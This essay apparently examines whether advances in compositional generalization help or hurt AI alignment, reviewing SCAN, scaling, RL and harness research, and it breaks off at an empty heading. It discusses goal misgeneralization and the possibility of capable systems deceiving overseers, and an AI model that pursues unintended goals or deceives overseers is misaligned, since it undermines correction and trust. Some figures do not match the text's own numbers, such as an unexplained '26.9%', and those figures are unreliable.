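# Does Progress on Compositional Generalization Help or Hurt AI Alignment?

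## Compositional generalization, alignment and the question between them

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A learner that knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" should understand "jump twice" the first time it comes up. People do this without noticing, but neural networks, the trainable programs behind modern AI, have often failed at it. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a well-known test called SCAN (2018) from commands like these.

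The ability also bears on AI alignment, the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. Deployed AI systems keep encountering situations that were not in their training, many of which combine familiar parts in new ways. Some researchers expect systems that handle such situations well to keep their intended goals in them too, and to become easier to predict. Others expect these systems mainly to become more capable, including at pursuing goals that nobody intended. Most of these researchers discuss generalization broadly and few mention compositional generalization by name, so applying their arguments to it requires an inference.

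### How many combinations there are

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give an exact definition. They describe every example by its components and call a problem compositional if each component, taken alone, has the same range of values in the test as in training. Only the combinations may be new. If the test includes a colour that was absent from training, the problem becomes one of interpolation or extrapolation. Their demonstration uses pictures of two simple objects. In each training picture, one object stayed in a standard form while the other varied in position, shape, size and colour. A simple network learned to draw these pictures almost perfectly from a list of the objects' properties. It then failed on pictures in which both objects varied at once, although each had varied separately in training.

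This matters because there are far more combinations than parts. If k attributes can each take n values, there are n × k parts to learn and n^k ways to combine them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) use this count of combinations in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 parts and 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. A million examples, each with a different combination, would cover about a tenth of them. An eleventh attribute adds only five parts but raises the number of combinations to 48,828,125. Real situations vary in far more than eleven ways, so neither a training set nor a safety test can cover every combination.

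Very large datasets have the same problem. In an earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the same three researchers charted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. Most of the pairs never occurred, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing. They also found that more images of the same pairs did not help a model with unseen pairs, while a greater variety of pairs did. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) shows the benefit of variety in a small, simple case, using the 32 possible pairs of four shapes and eight colours. Image generators trained on a quarter of the pairs drew 38.4% of the unseen ones correctly, and those trained on three quarters drew all of them correctly, with about 15,000 training images either way.

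A learner that does generalize compositionally can learn a lot from little data. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) proves that, for one type of generative model, the number of training settings needed grows in proportion to the number of factors d, while the number of new combinations the model can generate grows at least as fast as 2^d. With 20 factors, 2^d is over a million.

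Knowing the parts is sometimes not enough, because parts can change one another's effects. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained Transformers, the network design behind current language models, to turn one six-by-six board of digits into another through moves such as shifting a row or rotating a block. Their largest model solved 79.6% of unseen ordinary puzzles. On a set built to include moves that cancel or hide each other's effects, it solved 55.3% overall and only 15.8% of the puzzles with the longest solutions. When the researchers limited the interactions between moves, the solve rate returned to roughly the ordinary level. Conduct can have the same structure, as when permission to read a customer's file and permission to send e-mail are each harmless alone but together make a leak possible.

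### Right answers and separate parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity, meaning that a system able to handle some combinations can also handle the related ones. They explained this by proposing that the mind holds separate representations of John, Mary and loving, and builds both thoughts from them.

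Later work on neural networks kept the word "systematicity" but often dropped the explanation. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two properties. Behavioural systematicity, which benchmarks mostly measure, means answering correctly on new combinations of parts. Representational systematicity means encoding the parts separately and building answers from those encodings.

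Right answers do not show that a network has separate parts, because it may have memorized similar cases or picked up a rule of thumb that happens to work on the test. Psychologists had the same problem with animals. In one classic task, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals that seemed to grasp "same" and "different" were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained. Vegner and colleagues also cite a network that learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan to predict the next turn very well. Its internal map included impossible streets, and it produced far fewer valid routes when the experimenters forced it into detours. Conversely, in another experiment they describe, researchers could identify the separate parts from a network's internal activity, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar tasks and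 failed.

The gap closes under a much stricter demand on behaviour. Uselis and colleagues (2026) ask what must be true of a model that handles every combination. They assume standard training and a linear readout from the network's internal code. The readout must name each part correctly in every combination, with the same confidence whichever permitted training set it learned from. For attributes with two values each, they prove that the internal code must then be a sum, z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k, with one vector per part. Changing one attribute must also move the code at right angles to the change made by any other attribute. No finite test can show that a real model meets these conditions. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of image models, they found only part of this structure, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

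This matters for alignment because a thousand right answers on new combinations are weak evidence about the next one if the network got them by a shortcut. If the network builds its behaviour from separate parts, an inspector can use those parts to reason about what it will do. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that internal structure determines how a model behaves, including whether it is aligned, and that alignment therefore requires understanding how training data produce that structure.

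### Losing the skill or losing the goal

Capability is what a system can do, whatever goal it serves. It can be hard to separate from alignment. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program that its programmers intend to win, so a stronger program also does more of what they intend. Defining alignment by what a system *tries* to do separates the two, because a weak program that plays to win is then aligned but not very capable.

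Much current training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the system did, not on the goal behind it, so two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same reward.

They can diverge when the situation changes. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from those seen in training. As *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out, the label depends on which aspect one compares. For example, if a model has seen "jump" and "twice" in training but never together, "jump twice" is out-of-distribution as a pair, even though each word is familiar.

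A system can fail in such a situation in two ways. Suppose a delivery robot has trained on dry streets, where the right house always had a red door. In snow, it may lose its skill and get stuck. Or it may cross the snow easily but take the parcel to the wrong house because that house has a red door. In the second case, the robot has kept its skill but pursued an unintended goal. This is called goal misgeneralization, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. An AI safety textbook from the French organisation CeSIA treats capability robustness and goal robustness as separate measurements. A system has capability robustness if it stays competent when the situation changes and goal robustness if it keeps the same goal, and it can have either one without the other.

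An AI system that loses its skill tends to do limited damage, as when a delivery robot gets stuck in snow and fails to deliver. A system that keeps its skill but pursues an unintended goal can do more harm because it applies all its competence to that goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that advances in capability could make AI systems more effective at pursuing such goals and at deceiving their overseers.

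### Two expectations

The case that compositional generalization helps alignment starts from the same problem that motivates compositional generalization itself, which is that there are too many combinations to train on each one. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, observes that training good conduct for each scenario becomes harder as AI spreads into more uses, so good conduct has to generalize. The paper reports that training on beneficial traits improved alignment in out-of-distribution tests. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) reduce alignment to generalization and ask whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements not seen in training. If goals and rules combine as skills do, a system that has learned honesty in some settings and medicine in others should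 be honest when it gives medical advice, without separate training for that.

Beren Millidge makes the stronger claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that the ability to judge outcomes should generalize further than the ability to bring them about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward models that score a system's outputs in training work well even though they are often small additions to a much larger network. When in doubt, a judge can assume that an outcome is bad, but an agent still has to find a plan that works. Millidge adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it.

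Another hope is that compositional generalization will make AI systems more predictable. *Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes the engineering premise that understanding a complex system's smaller components makes the behaviour of the whole predictable, but expresses doubt that many deep-learning systems have the compositional property this requires. Progress on representational systematicity would supply some of what is missing, though better test scores alone might not.

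Those who expect harm doubt that goals generalize as well as skills. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, so systems converge on competence, but that nothing comparable draws their goals towards the ones their developers prefer. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction and produced hunger and sexual desire, which promoted reproduction well enough at the time. Human skills later generalized far enough to land people on the Moon, but the goal of reproduction did not generalize with them, and people invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

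A post written at the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, gives a mechanism. If flawed data teach a model that answers involving logarithms usually begin with a 2, the mistake shows up in use, because code fails or a simulated bridge behaves wrongly, and a competent model tracks it down. But no program crashes if flawed data teach the model to want to make people emotionally dependent on it. Whether it changes that desire depends on its other desires, which came out of the same training. There is also some evidence that alignment training carries over poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents meant to make a model aligned had an effect in cases close to the training material, but that the effect faded in more realistic conversations and tasks.

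If Soares is right, better compositional generalization would help a system pursue whatever goal it already has more skillfully and in more situations. It would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, since a system could combine skills into harmful abilities that nobody had trained or tested as a whole.

Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions. Millidge writes mostly about judging what is good, and Soares about what a system is motivated to do. A model could recognize good outcomes in every new combination and still not aim for them. Millidge concedes something close to this, admitting to an incomplete understanding of how training instils values in a system that acts. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), traces another part of the disagreement to assumptions about supervision. Human correction can keep goals and skills together as long as people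 oversee what the system learns, but a system that learns on its own creates new situations faster than anyone can check its goals in them. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

### Which advance comes first

Research that improves both skill and alignment also raises a question of timing. One established idea here is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He assumed that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. His examples were developing vaccines before biological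 weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before its offensive uses. An advance that helps offence and defence equally is neutral for security in most circumstances. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that it is often hard to say which technologies are protective.

Whether a particular advance in compositional generalization helps or hurts alignment then depends on the answers to four questions.

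1. Does the skill carry over to new combinations? Without that there is no advance to judge, and a high score on a test that a shortcut can solve does not settle it.
2. Does the goal carry over with the skill? An experiment can answer this only if its new situations separate the intended goal from others that earned the same reward in training.
3. Does the system become easier to predict or oversee? It might, if the advance gives it separate parts that people can inspect. It might also become harder to oversee, if the system now does in one hidden step what it used to write out.
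4. Would the advance have come anyway? If companies would soon have made it for commercial reasons, a safety researcher who makes it first adds little danger, and any gain in alignment is worth having. If they would not, the same work brings the capability forward along with the safety.

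## From the SCAN test to large models: where the progress came from

SCAN's history is long enough to show what specialised research and the general growth of AI models each contributed to compositional generalization. Lake and Baroni introduced the test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) to see whether modern neural networks could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's old challenge. The conference version appeared in 2018, the year usually given for the test.

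### The "jump" split

SCAN pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use only 13 words, and the sequences use only six actions. "Jump left" means a left turn and then a jump, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a sequence of actions, while "and" and "after" join two sequences. A learner that works out these few rules can carry out every command.

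The test's difficulty depends on which commands the experimenters withhold from training. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. When they withheld a random fifth of the commands, the best variant got 99.8% of the withheld commands right. But with random withholding, the training data still includes commands very similar to almost every test command.

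The "jump" split removes those related commands from training. "Jump" appeared often in training but only by itself, while "run", "walk" and "look" appeared in every kind of longer command. The test used longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network variant on this split got 1.2% right, and the variant that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%.

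The networks did well when the same experiment used "turn left" instead of "jump", with a top score of 90.3%. The action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, while the action of jumping appeared only as the answer to "jump". As a result, the network's internal representations did not group "jump" with similar words. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

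Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the score gradually, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32. Even the successes looked odd, because one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

Another split tested length. Training included every command that needs up to 22 actions, the test commands needed 24 to 48, and the best score was 20.8%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that commands like "walk around left thrice" need exactly 24 actions, so the split removed that pattern from training, and about 80% of the test commands contain it. A low score therefore reflects trouble with the missing pattern as well as with length. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

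Other researchers tried different networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. Their errors had no pattern, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a purpose-built network that did substantially better than other recurrent networks.

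### Two routes to near-perfect scores

One later advance involved no training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested versions of GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, on SCAN. The usual way to help such a model with a hard problem was chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few examples of step-by-step reasoning before the question. Least-to-most prompting adds an earlier stage, in which a prompt with eight examples shows the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. A second prompt, with 14 examples, shows it how to translate short commands into actions.

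*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example. The model breaks "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right" first. That answer then goes into the prompt for "look around right", and the process continues through the list, so each step adds only a little to what the prompt already contains.

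With the strongest version, code-davinci-002, the method scored 99.7% on the length split and did equally well on the other splits. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same 14 translation examples scored 16.2% on the length split. In the method's 13 errors on that split, the model either misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around" or treated "after" as "and".

The researchers chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so the model had to apply the rules rather than discover them from thousands of cases. The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same prompts, text-davinci-002 scored 76.0% (on a sample of 100 commands) and code-davinci-001 scored 60.7%.

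In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training instead. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice at combining words. They used an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 short episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar for made-up words. In one, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", so that "dax fep" means three red circles. Each episode supplied some worked examples and then asked about new combinations. Because the words' meanings changed between episodes, the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to learn how to infer meanings from the examples and combine them.

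Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who produced the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, while the network did so 82.4% of the time. The rates are close partly by design, because the network's training answers included typical human mistakes at roughly the rate people make them.

A version of the method also worked on SCAN. On the "jump" split, a Transformer's error rate was 99.27% with standard training and 0.22% with meta-learning. But on the length split, the meta-learning network failed on every command. It also failed on three kinds of more complex sentence in COGS, a test that turns English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the practised ones, and that practice alone will not make a standard network generalize to episodes of a different kind.

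Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, are more sceptical. They argue that a network can succeed at such tasks without compositionality, by learning the range of tasks that the experimenters' generator produces. In their experiment, networks had to shift or rotate a coloured shape in a picture. One network, built with a bias towards copying whole rows and columns of pixels, solved every new combination when shifting the shape but did not generalize when rotating it. Its internal features were not usefully compositional even where it scored perfectly. Because the bias was built into the network's design, the experiment supports their suspicion about meta-learning only indirectly.

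### Variety and quantity in the training data

In both advances, the researchers knew how the test was built and designed the prompts or the practice to fit it. Early evidence was mixed on whether more data and larger models would have been enough. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged a benchmark in which a model turns questions into formal queries. Compositional generalization stayed difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Qiu and others on similar tasks. After further training on the task, larger language models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models worked only from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller models with the extra training still beat them.

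Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied the question with artificial tasks whose structure they fully controlled. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed pool. A module is a set of numerical weights, and the chosen modules add up to a small network whose outputs the trained model has to reproduce. With 16 modules and three per task, there are 560 possible combinations, and each module can also vary in strength. The model was a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with nothing in its design to encourage composition.

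As the researchers added training tasks and enlarged the network, it began to solve the withheld tasks. They described the tasks to the network in six ways, including verbal instructions and worked examples. Whichever description they used, a large enough network's outputs on withheld tasks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

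A larger network can also memorize more, so it is not obvious that size should help. But memorizing every combination would take a network that grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can instead approximate every task in the family to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, where M is the number of modules. They prove that such a network exists. Training often found one in the experiments, but it remains an open question whether it is guaranteed to.

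The result requires that every module appear in the training tasks and that no group of modules appear only with one another. Performance also dropped when a few modules were rare. The paper's first version was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The published title has "can lead" instead, which fits these conditions better.

The image experiments by Uselis and colleagues are compatible with this, even though more pictures of the same pairs did not help. They used two attributes at a time, such as colour and shape, and controlled how many of the possible pairings the network saw. Quadrupling the number of pictures still left accuracy on unseen pairs 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But in that experiment, each of three colours appeared with only one shape. If everything red is square, no number of pictures can show a network whether a label refers to the colour or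 the shape. The delivery robot faced the same ambiguity because it always found a red door on the right house. Such training data also fail to meet the condition found by Redhardt and colleagues, because each colour and its shape form a group with no connection to the others.

The two papers therefore largely agree. When Redhardt and colleagues scale up data, they add new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues call diversity. The papers differ more on how much coverage is enough. In Uselis and colleagues' image experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90% on most datasets only once training covered more than three quarters of all pairs. In Redhardt and colleagues' artificial tasks, the share needed fell as the number of possible tasks grew. The image experiments used small grids of two attributes, which may explain some of the difference. They also provide less evidence about model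 size, which Redhardt and colleagues varied systematically.

When companies add more web pages to their training data, they add more copies of common combinations and also some new ones, so general scaling should improve compositional generalization, but unevenly. It is hard to predict where generalization will fall short. As Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the true parts behind real-world data, so nobody can check whether a training set covers them well enough.

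### Reading the parts from the network

Redhardt and colleagues also used a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to recover which modules a withheld task contained and how strongly. The readout recovered them almost perfectly in networks that generalized but worked poorly in those that did not. It worked poorly even when those networks had received the list of modules as input, because the information faded in the deeper layers. Four image generators were similarly more accurate on the kinds of scene whose parts the readout could recover.

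This could help with oversight. If an AI agent is about to combine reading a customer's file with sending an e-mail, an inspector with a reliable readout might see both parts before the agent acts. That application is an inference, because the experiments decoded the parts of artificial tasks and pictures, not goals. The researchers also knew which parts to look for because they had made the tasks, while an inspector of a commercial model would not know this in advance.

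A network with readable parts can also generalize poorly. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks on between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs, a readout could identify each attribute perfectly, but the networks' accuracy on unseen pairs was only 60 to 80%. The readout had an advantage because the researchers fitted it on examples of every pair, including those withheld from the networks. Someone inspecting a model could likewise identify its parts correctly and still mispredict its behaviour.

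*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. It finds consistent evidence that neural networks encode information compositionally, although many earlier studies found that they generalize poorly to new combinations. One explanation it offers is that networks develop compositional codes only for combinations they have encountered. If so, a readout of those codes would work in familiar situations but could fail in new ones, where an inspector needs it most.

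### What SCAN-style tests leave out

A high score on SCAN also measures a narrower ability than the word "generalization" suggests. A SCAN command spells out the actions and their order, so the model only has to interpret it. In the board puzzles of Qi and colleagues, the model has to find the moves itself. Agents in real use usually have to do the same, since people give them a goal and leave the steps to them.

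To measure the difference, Qi and colleagues made the puzzles more like SCAN by supplying all the correct moves except the last. The largest model's solve rate rose from 55.3% to 65.3% with one attempt per puzzle, and from 61.6% to 78.4% when it had eight attempts and only one had to work. They describe this as a return to roughly the level of ordinary unseen puzzles. That is true for eight attempts, where the ordinary level was 80.2%, but with one attempt the model was still 14 points below the ordinary level for one attempt.

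Many tests measure generalization mainly by whether models can handle longer sequences than those in training. In this experiment, the models scored well below their ordinary results even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. Larger models did better, and the smallest, with about a million parameters, solved only 16.1% of the puzzles. But the largest had 88 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would close at that scale.

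### Whether the progress would have come anyway

The best evidence that dedicated research contributed to progress comes from comparisons that changed only the technique. With meta-learning, the same kind of network went from almost total failure to almost total success on the "jump" split. Least-to-most prompting raised the same language model's accuracy on the length split from 16.2% to 99.7%.

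Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, found a similar effect outside language. In their puzzles, an object's shape, its colour and a neighbouring object each trigger a change, such as a rotation or a shift. The model sees examples of the triggers singly and in pairs, and has to predict what all three do together. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained by meta-learning, clearly beat GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general models from OpenAI and Google that have since been superseded. It also matched the model that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a puzzle-solving competition, even though that model had about 1,400 times as many parameters. But the small network had trained on nearly 83,000 episodes of this kind of puzzle, while the general models had only the examples in their prompts. The result shows that targeted training can make up for small size on a narrow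 task, but leaves open whether such training would improve a general model.

The SCAN results are also evidence for general scaling. Researchers had built many specialised systems for the test and trained them on more than 15,000 examples. GPT-3, a general language model built by OpenAI, needed 22 examples in its prompts. With those prompts, the score varied by up to 39 points between versions of the model. A good prompt could draw out an ability that came largely from general training. Redhardt and colleagues report that a plain network can learn to compose without special design. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) calls scale "certainly a factor" but also cites evidence that networks improve with the right incentives and practice. It adds that small changes to the input can still alter their behaviour unexpectedly.

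Some of the dedicated work entered wider use. Zhou and colleagues also applied least-to-most prompting to mathematical word problems and to a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. On twelve-word lists, the method scored 74.0%, against 31.8% for a comparable chain-of-thought prompt. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) presents it as a general prompting strategy, alongside a similar one called decomposed prompting. There is less evidence that meta-learning for compositionality entered wider use. Lake and Baroni suggested that developers could alternate it with a large language model's ordinary training, but they did not test this.

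None of these experiments measures what would have happened without the dedicated research. That would require training two general models with the same computing power, one with the technique and one without, and comparing them on a wide range of work. On the evidence available, most of the general ability would probably have come anyway, because it depended on larger models and more varied data, which companies were pursuing for commercial reasons. Least-to-most prompting would probably have come anyway too. Its inventors worked at Google, it extended a method already in use, and anyone with access to a capable model could easily have tried it. The dedicated research clearly led to high scores on its own tests sooner, but its effect on general capability looks small. RL on composed tasks may be a stronger case of dedicated research adding capability, because it changes the model itself.

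## Training on parts and testing on whole tasks

Reinforcement learning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Developers can reward the model for single skills, which are easy to check, or for whole tasks that combine several skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Training on whole tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills did little to improve performance on whole tasks.

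### Tasks as graphs of skills

He and colleagues describe a task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow leads from a result to the step that needs it. The simplest tasks are chains that repeat one skill, such as inserting several numbers into a list. Mixed chains switch between skills, such as inserting and deleting. Branching tasks split into separate chains whose results the model later has to merge.

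The test problems use data structures (the lists, trees and tables in which programs store information) because a program can compute the one right answer to each problem. A single-skill problem might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert a 4 at position 2. Positions count from zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might then ask the model to delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert a 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. A model that mistakenly put the 4 at position 1 would end with [4, 5, 2, 3], even if it did both later steps correctly.

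The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, only on single-skill problems and another only on composed ones. They rewarded both copies only for correct final answers. A problem's length is the size of its starting list and, in composed problems, also the number of operations. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

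Single-skill training helped slightly on chains that repeat one skill but gave little or no gain over the original model on mixed chains. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The gap was widest on branching tasks, in which the model had to build a tree of summaries from a list of numbers. Every version was nearly perfect at the separate skills, but the accuracy of the copy trained on them soon fell to almost zero on whole trees as the problems grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

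Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but a composed problem contains several operations, so the copy trained on composed problems practised more operations. This extra practice cannot explain much of the gap on branching tasks, because even the original model had nearly mastered the separate skills those tasks use. Training on composed problems brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a skill absent from training, such as dividing a set of points along a chosen dimension.

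A small trial with tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, gave the same result. Models trained on requests that need one call, such as looking up the weather in one city, did poorly on requests that need several. Training on requests that need several calls worked for both kinds. This evidence is preliminary, according to He and colleagues.

Other work also suggests that models need to see combinations in training. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du et al., 2026) reports that adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised a model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, from −22.75 to 23.91. In robotics, *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na et al., 2026) studied robot-control models that had learned to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate.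 Such a model may follow what it sees instead of the instruction when told to put the yellow cube on the green plate, and carry out a combination it already knows. The robot then does the wrong task competently, like the delivery robot that goes to the red door. Training on altered instructions for the same scenes made the models more successful on new combinations.

### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

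Compounding errors are part of the explanation. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model can therefore score 99% on single skills and still fail most tasks of that length.

The other part is that a whole task leads the model into states that single-skill training rarely or never covered. He and colleagues combine the two effects in one bound:

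P(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems. C is the largest ratio, across all states, between how often a state comes up during a whole task and how often it came up in single-skill training. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only if training covered the states in exactly the proportions they occur in the task. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and perfectly matched training, the bound guarantees that the model fails at most 10% of the time.

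Suppose every whole task passes through a certain state, but only one training problem in 1,000 contains it. C is then at least 1,000, so the guarantee disappears. A model that always goes wrong in that state, and nowhere else, scores 99.9% on single skills and fails every whole task.

The problem is worse for branching tasks. When two branches are both ready for their next step, the model has to choose between them, and no single-skill problem requires that choice. He and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, even perfect accuracy on single skills cannot rule out failure on the whole task.

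Errors that compound over many steps can be fixed when compounding is the only problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks and no errors in 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only what that move required. They repeated each call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and threw out malformed replies, which are often a sign of faulty reasoning. By their formula, if a call is right 99% of the time and the winner needs a four-vote lead, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99%.

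The method works only if someone defines the steps in advance and the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model is consistently wrong in an unfamiliar state, taking more votes won't fix the mistake. Voting therefore corrects random errors but not those caused by the gaps in coverage that He and colleagues describe.

### A harness that keeps each call familiar

Another approach is to keep the model out of unfamiliar states. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what each model call receives and does. In many harnesses, each call receives the full record of the task so far, which looks less like the training data as it grows. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses that instead split a new task so that every call receives familiar input, a property they call "locally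 in-distribution".

Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a design that Zhang and Khattab earlier proposed with Tim Kraska. The harness stores a long document outside the model's view. A coordinating call, the root, inspects small pieces of the document and writes code that sends slices to other model calls and combines their answers. To count the spam messages in a large collection, for example, the root can write a program that sends out batches for labelling and adds up the results. A collection eight times as long needs more batches, but the program and each labelling request stay much the same. An RLM can learn how to split a task through RL, whereas in least-to-most prompting the researchers supplied the method.

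Zhang and colleagues trained models on short versions of six kinds of task and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. At the extreme, the documents grew from at most 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to as many as 4 million. The RLM's scores on the long versions rose with its training scores and often came close to them. Without a harness, the same model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not make further model calls did well when code alone could solve the problem, as in tracing routes through a graph, but did poorly when the task required many separate judgements about meaning.

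Some of the learned strategies also carried over between subjects. After training to sort questions by type, the RLM improved at identifying spam. After training to find texts with similar writing styles, it improved at finding analogous mathematics problems. The tasks in each pair share almost no content, but the same way of dividing up the work works for both.

Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks whose structure did not match the training tasks. RL on the short tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score in the RLM harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, study separate examples from each benchmark, work out a suitable way to divide the task, and create artificial practice tasks that called for the same method. Some of these practice tasks used prepared answers in place of real sub-calls. Training Qwen3.8-27B to imitate successful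 runs produced RLM-27B, which averaged 58.5, 12.4 points above the original score, with about half the tokens.

The 26.9% figure therefore measures a narrower ability than dividing up any new task. The practice tasks had new content, but their designers knew which benchmarks they were preparing for. The gains were also uneven. The score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on one test of long documents but barely changed on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark.

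This method need not contradict He and colleagues, even though it trains the root separately from the calls it relies on. The root only divides the task and combines the results, so its training covers what single-skill training leaves out. The code also passes intermediate results along exactly, so the model does not have to keep track of them itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the record accumulates again. They combined 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time into sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If only random errors mattered, the model should have completed about 0.975^4, or 90%, of the sequences. It completed 55.2%. The researchers had picked tasks on which the model did well, so the real expectation is somewhat lower than 90%, but the shortfall is still large. After training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh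 copy of the harness each time, the model completed 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt without the training lowered the rate to 47.2%.

### What an overseer gains and loses

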